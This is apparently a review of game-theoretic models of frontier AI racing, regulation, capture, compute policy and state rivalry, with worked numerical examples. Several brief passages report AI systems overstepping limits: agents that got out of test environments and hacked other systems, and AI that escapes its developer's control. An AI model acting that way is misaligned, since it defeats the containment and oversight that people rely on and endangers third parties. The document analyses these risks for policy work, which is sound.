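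The example assumes that a second racer does not make a disaster more likely. If it does, the firm still joins as long as the risk of disaster stays below 40 percent. With four rivals already racing, the firm would have only a one-in-five chance of the prize and would stay out if joining raised the risk above about 34 percent. A firm therefore has a selfish reason to stay out if it thinks its own entry makes the race much more dangerous, but not if it thinks disaster is coming anyway.

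*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating investment in AGI as a financial option. In a range of parameter values that the paper calls the "suicide region", competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. Both results give reason to doubt that a severe enough shared risk will make firms hold back.

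In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom only when the market is above the critical size. In a smaller market, more resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce risk when there are many competitors and increase it when there are few.

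### How the number of laboratories changes their speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure that each additional laboratory creates. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. A slower takeoff gives safety research more time, so up to a point each month of delay reduces the total hazard. Gan calls that reduction the value of a month.

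A laboratory slows down until the value of a month falls to a level that Gan calls its hurdle. Under a common rule that sets one speed for all, the hurdle is the monthly discount rate *r*, which is what everyone loses by getting the benefits of AI a month later. For a laboratory racing *N* − 1 others, it is

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π,

where π is the commercial prize as a share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning it. The first term is larger than *r* because a laboratory that slows down alone loses a full month of benefits but removes only its own part of the industry's hazard. The second term is the prize it risks losing to its rivals. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25 percent, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

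| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two laboratories racing** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| **Three laboratories racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five laboratories racing** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Three, with no reward for arriving early** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Three under a common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

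The row for three racing laboratories is an input to the model. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would devote half their computing power to capability. The other rows show what would change if that scenario were right. If full speed carried a risk below about 12 percent, no value of κ would make three laboratories choose to devote half.

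The prize's share of the danger is also hard to determine, because it depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize first stops depending on speed, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes about 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each laboratory first takes full account of the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, which leaves only 39 percent of the gap to the prize. The two causes multiply each other, so neither figure is the true share. Gan's average of the two is 65 percent.

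Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but their models hold different things fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In Gan's model, each newcomer brings its own computing power, and the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. In a variant where each newcomer adds its own hazard, laboratories may slow down when they face more rivals, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five. A model of a merger should therefore specify whether the merged laboratory will run one project or two, and whether it will keep both partners' computing power.

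The models differ more on whether one laboratory can slow the others by slowing down itself. UChicago Harris reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors should slow down too if one laboratory credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model of *N* laboratories, rivals slow down in response to a small cut in speed only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory would have without it. With two laboratories, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Gan finds that a large cut by one of three laboratories does slow the other two, but only part of the way. One laboratory's restraint therefore reduces risk much less than the same limit applied to all.

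Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability research at once. No laboratory could then get ahead, and all would share the hazard from each one's research, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This depends on full and immediate publication, because a laboratory gains a head start from research it publishes late or keeps private. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published research too.

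### Stopping when a rival may not notice

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan, each laboratory chooses its policy once and cannot react to the others. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch and react to each other. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops developing it, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. Better technology raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. The danger comes from developing new technology, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning from what they have built with no further risk.

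If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where the hazard first reaches the percentage growth in profit that a firm would get by continuing while its rival stood still. Beyond that point, a firm left racing alone would choose to stop. Its rival knows this, so the rival can stop first and expect the other to follow. The argument also works for more than two firms, because the last one left would stop, so the second-last can safely stop, and so on back to the first. With perfect information about conduct, the number of firms therefore matters much less than in the earlier models.

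Fudenberg and Koh then delay the news. In their worked example, profits are worth the following to each firm, measured in units of its current profit:

- 10 if both firms stop now;
- 1.18 if both race until disaster;
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out.

A firm that stops first is betting that its rival will notice soon. If the rival takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice, the bet is not worth making, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If the average is shorter, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

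Fifteen units is a long time in this example, since a race leads to disaster after one unit on average. The firms would still stop racing even if news travelled slowly, because a safe future is worth much more to them than a race. So slow monitoring alone is a weak explanation for why firms like these keep racing.

Distrust could be a better one. In the next version, each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With the example's numbers, and if news takes two time units on average, an agreement to stop on a set date can hold only if each firm thinks there is at least a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational. For a firm to stop first without an agreement, it must think that chance is at least 17 percent. Below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. The thresholds are low because, as before, a small chance of getting 10 instead of 1.18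 is worth some risk.

Faster news of a rival's actions can make an agreement harder to keep, because a firm can keep racing past the agreed date and stop only once it sees that its rival has stopped. For example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes longer than 2.3 time units on average to arrive, the firms can agree to stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they cannot, because a firm loses little by waiting to see whether its rival stops. If it takes less than 0.6 units, a firm is better off stopping first, since a rational rival will soon follow.

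### Pacing development to safety research

Laboratories can also slow down or pause temporarily. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a full pause to racing at speed 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms face no risk while both stay at or below the threshold, but if either is above it, disaster arrives for both at rate λ. Pausing does not remove this risk until safety research catches up.

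A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If two tied firms advance together at full speed, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If they keep pace with safety instead, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. With a discount rate *r* and a constant hazard, the two futures are worth

pacing: 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1 ÷ (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

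Pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), meaning the risk it avoids is at least as large as the growth it gives up. If safety research moves at half speed and α − β is 0.1, pacing gives up growth of 0.05, so it matches joint racing when the hazard λ is 0.05 and is better above that. With time in years, a hazard of 0.05 is about a 5 percent chance of disaster a year.

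A joint gain does not guarantee that the firms will pace. Take α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, which fit the example. The model then has three ranges:

| Hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.05** | Racing only |
| **0.05 to 0.15** | Either racing or pacing |
| **Above 0.15** | Pacing only |

The middle range is like a stag hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A leader that slows down alone loses its lead and is safe only until its rival catches up. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.15 here.

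The upper limit depends on α but not β, while the joint gain depends on α − β. If α were 1 and β were 0.9, pacing would still benefit both firms from a hazard of 0.05 upward, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.5. Fierce competition can therefore keep firms racing even when both would gain a lot by stopping. Faster safety research lowers both limits, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If α and β are again 0.3 and 0.2, the limits are 0.01 and 0.03 when *g* is 0.9.

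Firms can keep each other to the slower pace by threatening to race forever if either one breaks away. But pacing has to start before safety research is too far behind. If the gap is already large, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the leader keeps racing.

The threat also works less well if a firm can hide its best models. Fudenberg and Koh assume in one version that a new model stays secret for a fixed time before its release, and earns profits and creates risk only after that. A firm that cheats can then build up a lead before its rival reacts. The table gives the longest period of secrecy under which pacing can survive, calculated from their formula with the numbers above and a discount rate of 0.2:

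| Hazard per year | Longest secrecy that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| **0.05** | None |
| **0.06** | About 8 months |
| **0.10** | About 4 years |
| **0.15 or more** | Any length |

Secrecy is most harmful when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because a small lead is then enough to tempt a firm to cheat.

### Why the models disagree about transparency

The 2013 model and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* appear to imply opposite advice. In the 2013 model, laboratories are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities, or even their own, whereas in the later model they can hold back only if they learn of each other's progress soon enough.

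The two models differ mainly in whether a laboratory can respond to what it learns. Each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others. It cannot reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one, so it can use the information only to work out how little safety it needs to win. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms choose repeatedly. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the rival knows this in advance. Permanent secrecy would make that response impossible, and pacing would collapse in the middle range of hazards.

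The models also differ in what players learn about their rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, capabilities are known from the start and firms learn what their rivals have done since. The later models therefore do not show that Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 result is wrong.

The 2013 model also assumes that the tiniest lead decides the race, which limits its result even for choices that firms make only once. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model a race between states, which could as well be laboratories, and let chance affect who wins. They find that players who learn they are close may cut corners to win, while players who learn they are far apart compete less. If a small lead improves the odds only slightly, even close rivals gain little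 by cutting corners, so openness can make the race safer.

In practice, it may be hard for a laboratory to show that it is keeping to an agreed pace without also showing how capable its models are. If it publishes test results for an unreleased model, its rivals can see both whether it has kept to the pace and how close they are to overtaking it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside laboratories could shorten the period of secrecy. If these evaluators announced only whether each laboratory had kept to the agreed pace, they would expose cheating while revealing less about which laboratory was ahead.

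Monitoring is also less useful if one laboratory can gain a permanent and decisive lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can always punish cheating later, until a disaster ends the game. But a laboratory close to a permanent lead would have little to fear from being caught, because its rivals would have no later chance to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verifying research slows the race during development but creates instability in the final "breakout" stage.

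### Waiting for a rival to deploy first

Laboratories also learn from the results of their rivals' product releases. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each deploy an AI system immediately or test it privately and decide later. Deployment shows for certain whether a system is safe, while a test may miss a fault. If a deployed system is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. The firms' systems may share the same faults, because developers increasingly build on similar foundations. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival follows.

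Suppose that a safe system earns 1 in each of two periods, that each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe one costs its firm 5. Tests are perfect, the first firm to deploy keeps 80 percent of the market, and firms that deploy together share both the profits and the costs. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is Choi and colleagues'.) A firm's expected payoff is then:

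| | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Both firms test first** | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **It deploys at once, its rival tests** | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| **It tests, its rival deploys at once** | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| **Both deploy at once** | 0.38 | 0.30 |

In both columns, the firms do better if both test first than if both deploy immediately. With unrelated risks, the game is a stag hunt. A firm wants to test if its rival does, but it should deploy immediately if it thinks there is more than an 8 percent chance that its rival will. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome in such cases a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". With identical risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each firm deploys immediately whatever it expects its rival to do. If one firm's system is safe, the other's is too, so a firm with a safe system is more likely to have a competitor later and gains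 more by getting ahead of it.

Competition can also make firms too slow. If the risks stay the same but tests reveal nothing and the first firm to deploy keeps only 55 percent of the market, a firm expects a profit of 0.36 by waiting while its rival deploys and 0.30 by deploying alongside it. It would therefore rather let its rival find out whether the technology is safe. If both wait, neither learns anything, and both get 0 because deploying later without new information is not worth the risk. If one had deployed at once, their combined expected profit would have been 0.6.

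Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms tend to go from deploying too early to deploying too late, compared with what would maximise their joint profits. At still higher risks, they would not deploy early even if they acted together.

All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm, which is plausible for a product that gives bad medical advice or exposes customers' data. But a developer might be unable to withdraw a system that escapes its control, and a rival that had waited to learn from the failure could then suffer the same catastrophe as the firm that caused it.

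## Model a government and the companies it regulates

In several of the race models, a limit on every laboratory works better than restraint by one, but none of them includes a player who could impose that limit. A government can impose it, but has costs and interests of its own, so a modeller has to explain why the government would enforce a rule as well as why it would write one.

### Who moves first

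Regulation usually happens in sequence. A government sets a rule and firms respond, or firms release something new and the government responds. Economists model this as a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader moves first, and the follower sees the move and makes its best reply. The leader can predict that reply, so it chooses the move that will leave it best off after the follower replies.

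The order can decide the outcome, as an example with invented numbers shows. The government's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm is careful | Firm is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Government enforces** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Government does not enforce** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |

Enforcement lowers the government's payoff by 1 whatever the firm does. It lowers a careful firm's payoff by 1, through paperwork, and a hasty firm's by 3, through fines. If both choose at the same time, the government does better by not enforcing and the firm is hasty, so the government gets 1 and the firm gets 4. The result is the same if the firm moves first. But if the government moves first and cannot reverse its choice, it enforces and the firm is careful, so the government gets 3 and the firm gets 2.

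Random inspections would be better still for the government. The firm prefers to be careful once the chance of enforcement is above one half, so a government that commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time gets a payoff of almost 3.5. The US Federal Air Marshals have similarly used a leader-follower model to allocate their officers.

All of this depends on the government being unable to change its mind, because moving first helps only a player that can commit to its choice. Once the firm has been careful, the government would save 1 by skipping the enforcement it promised, and a firm that expects this will be hasty.

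*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) was an early attempt to apply this kind of game to AI. In it, a firm chooses its research and products to maximise its return, and a regulator chooses rules to minimise harm. Zhang, Yue and Fang propose that firms should lead in ordinary civil uses, where regulators cannot foresee how the technology will develop and mistakes do little harm, as when a shopping site recommends the wrong product. They say regulators should lead in medicine, finance, self-driving cars and military uses, and for any system above some threshold of capability.

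Zhang and colleagues write down both versions of the game but solve neither. They choose the leader by asking who ought to lead, which is reasonable for designing a policy but predicts poorly what will happen. For example, a regulator with no inspectors is a follower even in military matters, and a laboratory that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) has made a move that no later rule can undo.

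### Players who copy what pays

In evolutionary game theory, players imitate one another instead of calculating their best replies. There is a large population of each kind of player. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with that of another player of the same kind, and is likely to copy the other player's move if that player is doing better. Moves with high payoffs spread, and a mix of moves is stable if the few players who try something else do worse.

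The main model of this kind for AI regulation comes from Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, which appeared in a journal in 2026. Users adopt an AI product or refuse it, firms make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or don't. In one of their numerical examples, each adoption is worth 4 to the firm and 4 to the regulator, whose funding grows with the use of AI. A safe product is also worth 4 to the user. Safety costs the firm 0.5, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it has to punish someone. The fine is 1.5. When users adopt, the payoffs are:

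| | Firm | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe product, enforcement** | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Safe product, no enforcement** | 3.5 | 4 |
| **Unsafe product, enforcement** | 2.5 | 3 |
| **Unsafe product, no enforcement** | 4 | 4 |

In both cases the regulator does better by not enforcing, so enforcement dies out however large the fine is. Firms then save 0.5 by neglecting safety. Users keep adopting an unsafe product if it still does them some good, and stop if it harms them.

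One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe firms. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of punishment by 1.5, as in some of the simulations by Alalawi and colleagues. While users keep adopting AI, regulators do better by enforcing if more than a third of firms are unsafe, and firms do better by being safe if more than a third of regulators enforce. When most firms are safe, regulators find little to catch and stop enforcing. Unsafe firms then multiply, regulators start enforcing again, and the cycle repeats.

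The model's equations imply that a third of firms are unsafe on average over a cycle, and that a larger fine would not change this. If the fine doubles, enforcement by only a sixth of regulators is enough to keep firms safe, so regulators enforce half as much and firms are unsafe as often as before. Cheaper enforcement or a larger reward would lower the share of unsafe firms, because both change what the regulator gains.

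The other remedy is to have users who adopt a product only if its regulator has a reputation for enforcing. A lax regulator then saves 0.5 but loses the 4 that it would have earned from adoption. Safe products and real enforcement are stable together if two conditions hold:

- the fine is larger than the cost of safety;
- the regulator's funding from adoption is larger than the cost of enforcement.

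If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, the second condition fails and enforcement collapses. Discerning users can then be worse off than trusting ones, because they refuse products that would have done them some good even if unsafe.

A stable outcome may still be hard to reach. With these numbers, even if every regulator enforces, safety pays only once a third of users are adopting. A population that begins with little trust may never get there. (The 2024 text also lists safe firms with no enforcement as stable in one version of the model. That is a slip, since any firm could then save 0.5 by dropping its precautions without risking a fine.)

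### Journalists, and users who check

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models how users might learn which regulators enforce the rules. It adds a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who can investigate either firms or regulators. Commentators also follow their own interests. They gain reputation by being right and lose it by being wrong, and they pay to investigate.

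If commentators investigate firms and report accurately, no regulator is needed. An unsafe firm loses its customers, worth 4, which is a much heavier penalty than a fine of 1.5. If they investigate regulators instead, the two conditions for discerning users still apply, and investigating must also be worth the cost:

cost of investigating < chance of error without it × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong).

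In one example, a commentator who does not investigate is wrong half the time, and commentators gain 1 for being right and lose 1 for being wrong. An investigation is then worth up to 1, so commentators will investigate if it costs 0.5. If it costs 5, they will guess unless the gain from being right is more than 9.

Reporting on firms therefore depends on fewer conditions than reporting on regulators, but it is harder to do. A journalist can find out whether an agency has carried out its inspections much more easily than whether an unreleased model is safe.

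*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models firms and users without a regulator. Users can pay for media reports on firms' safety that are right 90 percent of the time, follow free reports that are right half the time, adopt every product or adopt none. In one case, a safe product is worth 0.4 to both the firm and the user, safety costs the firm 0.1, and a good report costs the user 0.1. If all other users adopt everything, firms gain from being safe once about 31 percent of users follow good reports. But when every firm is safe, a user who adopts everything gets 0.4, while one who pays for reports gets only 0.26, because of the fee and the occasional wrong report. Users then stop paying, firms become careless, and good reports become valuable again.

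That cycle is the better of two outcomes. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that 38.6 percent of the starting mixes they tried led instead to unsafe products that nobody used. Small simulated populations, in which players occasionally try a move at random, could recover from that state.

Users can also check for themselves. In *Trust or Check?* by Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), a user deals with the same firm many times, and trust means checking it less often. A fixed penalty for unsafe firms replaces the regulator as a player. In one set of simulations, the penalty is 0.1 and safety costs 0.5, so the penalty is too small to deter unsafe firms by itself. But a customer who checks leaves an unsafe firm after the first of ten rounds. Over the ten rounds, the firm earns an average of 0.39 a round from that customer, compared with 3.5 for a safe firm. If about 11 percent of users check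 and the rest adopt regardless, firms do better by being safe.

Checking is again hard to sustain, because it costs something and seems pointless once firms behave well. Bashir and colleagues find that firms become safe when checks are cheap, alternate between safe and unsafe when a check costs 0.5, and end up unsafe when it costs 1. A penalty larger than the cost of safety would make a market with safe, widely used products stable even if nobody checked. But if unsafe products harm users, a market with unsafe products and no customers is also stable, so cheap checks would still help a population reach the better outcome.

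In these models, discerning users restrain firms because the users themselves suffer the harm. A hospital has good reason to drop an AI that gives bad medical advice, but a customer has much less reason to drop one that helps a stranger build a weapon. User trust is therefore a weak substitute for enforcement when the harm falls on wider society. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this kind of harm.

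The assumption of large populations also fits some parts of the industry better than others. Alalawi and colleagues simulate 100 regulators and 100 firms, which could describe private auditors and the many companies that build products on top of AI models. A handful of frontier laboratories facing one national agency have few others to copy and good reason to calculate, so a leader-follower game suits them better. (In some studies, such as *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the parts instead.)

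### Regulators who gain from looking away

A regulator whose funding grows with the use of AI may prefer not to know that a product is unsafe. Firms can strengthen that incentive with money, political support or the prospect of a well-paid job. Political scientists call a regulator "captured" when it has come to serve the firms it oversees.

The payoffs in *Trust AI Regulation?* can show how the two problems differ. Suppose users discover lax enforcement with some probability, and refuse the product if they do. A regulator that enforces the rules gets 3.5. One that does not gets 4 if users never find out and 0 if they do. Even without a bribe from a firm, the regulator therefore prefers not to enforce if the chance of discovery is below 12.5 percent.

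Suppose the cost of safety rises from 0.5 to 1.2, which is still less than the fine, and the chance of discovery is 15 percent. Left alone, the regulator would enforce, because looking away is worth only 3.4 to it, 0.1 less than enforcing. But the firm gets 3.4 from an unsafe product and a lax regulator, compared with 2.8 from a safe product, so it gains 0.6 if the regulator looks away. A favour worth between 0.1 and 0.6 would therefore make both better off. The chance of discovery would have to exceed about 21 percent to prevent the deal, and that threshold rises with the cost of safety, so the regulator has to be watched more closely as safety gets more expensive.

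Public blame can give governments some reason to regulate even where users suffer no harm. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models government regulators alongside AI companies and users. The regulators tend towards inaction as the cost of regulating rises, but they regulate more when failing to act does more damage to their reputation. Voters can punish a government for harm to people who never used the product, while customers have little reason to punish a company for such harm. Companies can respond by lobbying over the rule before it is adopted.

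### Suppliers of computing power

A government can act on laboratories indirectly. They all need chips and data centres, so whoever sets the price of computing power can influence how they behave.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models laboratories that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a laboratory's chance of winning the race but may also make its system harder to keep safe. This is one form of the "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

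Three numbers determine whether cheap computing power is dangerous. Let α be how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it, β how strongly performance responds, and θ how much each gain in performance reduces safety. If a laboratory doubles its spending on both, the odds that it avoids a disaster are multiplied by

2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the laboratory starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling everything lowers that chance to about 88 percent if θ is 1.5, but raises it to about 91 percent if θ is 0.5. For identical laboratories, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. A tax on chips could therefore make AI more dangerous if safety research benefits so much from extra computing power that θ is less than α/β.

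A small subsidy for one laboratory's computing power can increase the risk of disaster, because the laboratory may use it to improve performance. A very large subsidy can bring the risk close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured laboratory can concentrate on safety. This assumes that laboratories care about performance only as a way to win. Subsidising the most careful laboratory often makes a disaster more likely if that laboratory is only somewhat more careful than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

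The price-setter in their model wants safety, so it resembles a government more than a chip maker. A supplier that earns 10 from each of five laboratories would lose almost all of its 50 if it gave one of them nearly free chips and drove the other four out of the race. A government that wanted this outcome would have to pay for it or compel it.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, do model a profit-seeking supplier, which owns a large AI model and charges two competing firms to adapt and run it. In their model, subsidies for computing power help consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap, while policies that make the two firms compete on price help only when those costs are high. But the paper measures only the benefit to consumers and leaves out catastrophic risk. To study a profit-seeking supplier that also affects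 that risk, a modeller would have to combine this approach with one that includes it.

A government could also regulate how laboratories use the computing power they have. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent to serve customers. A regulator wants more for safety and has to decide whether to take it from capability research or from customers.

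Taking computing power from capability research gives safety work more time, but it also delays the day when that research is finished and its computing power becomes available to customers. In Gan's baseline, customers lose less from this delay than from giving up some of their own computing power now if they would receive less than 63.5 percent of the computing power after that day. If they would receive more, they lose less by giving up some now. If full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, taking computing power from customers, mostly early on, reduces the risk to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

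Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys, and represents its rivals only as a deadline. A real laboratory could relabel capability research as safety research, and Gan acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart. If the laboratory were a player, it would choose how honestly to report, and the regulator would have to choose how often to check.

### American and European enforcement in 2026

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Formally, then, the laboratory moves first by deciding whether to take part, and the government responds to what it sees.

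On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The withdrawal fits a game in which the firm moves first and the government responds. OpenAI's restraint looks more like a response to a government that had already moved, since every laboratory now knew it might have to withdraw models too. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

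A threat of this kind makes firms careful only if being careful protects them. Suppose, for illustration, that precautions cost a laboratory 1 and a forced withdrawal costs it 10. If the government would withdraw 30 percent of hasty releases and 5 percent of careful ones, precautions reduce the laboratory's expected loss from withdrawal by 2.5, so it takes them. If the government would instead withdraw 25 percent of careful releases, precautions reduce that loss by only 0.5, so the laboratory does not take them. Laboratories therefore need to know what the government is looking for. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy might stop laboratories from gaming the tests, but it makes it harder for them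 to work out which precautions would protect them from a withdrawal.

The European Union comes closer to the game in which the regulator leads. It wrote its AI Act first, and laboratories have had to plan around it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

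That may not satisfy the condition that the fine must exceed the cost of safety. If an unsafe provider has an even chance of receiving the maximum fine, it expects to lose 1.5 percent of its turnover, so the fine alone will not persuade it to take precautions that cost more than that. Losing market access could matter more. A firm that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would lose 10 percent of a year's turnover if the Commission shut it out for six months.

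The European case has three moves: the regulator sets a rule, the firm responds, and the regulator decides whether to enforce it. A two-move game in which the regulator leads assumes enforcement, but the regulators in *Trust AI Regulation?* prefer not to enforce. The first large test of enforcement may come soon. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the laboratories moved first in this area, and Europe would need a new rule before it could enforce anything.

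## Model rival states

A government can slow its own laboratories but not those of a rival state, and in the United States this is a common argument against regulating AI at all. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put it as a comparison of payoffs when he said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

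Most models of the contest have two states, usually the United States and China. Each chooses between holding back and racing towards AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field). Researchers disagree about whether these states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, where enough trust would let both hold back.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before they attack it. It rests on four assumptions:

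- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A state's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- The rival is racing already or soon will be.

On these assumptions, a state does best by racing alone (4) and worst by holding back alone (0). Both states do better under mutual restraint (3) than in a mutual race (2), but each does better by racing, whatever the other does.

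The strongest version of this case also claims that racing makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because the leader in that model takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But two states cannot both be far ahead, and each shortens the other's lead by racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China waiting peacefully while the United States finishes, and then accepting American terms. It also depends on the American government actually using its lead for safety.

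Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a race is then dangerous in three ways:

- **War.** If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Good security does not remove the problem, because a rival that can steal the research keeps up, and one that cannot may attack.
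- **Loss of control.** An AI able to defeat every army is the worst kind to lose control of. An advantage that large probably also requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- **Domestic upheaval.** The few people in command of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. A democracy could win the race and stop being a democracy.

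For these reasons they rank mutual restraint far above everything else. Here are one state's payoffs under each view:

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Katzke and Futerman** | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, counting the risks of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **The same, with a smaller prize** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

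(Katzke and Futerman's own table is a stag hunt only if the column player's number comes first. In the usual order, restraint would be the best reply to everything.)

With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race. The threshold is this high because they set the payoff for mutual restraint at 10. They write that their analysis holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly, and mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium. But if its payoff were 2.1, a state should race even if it thought its rival was only 10 percent likely to do so.

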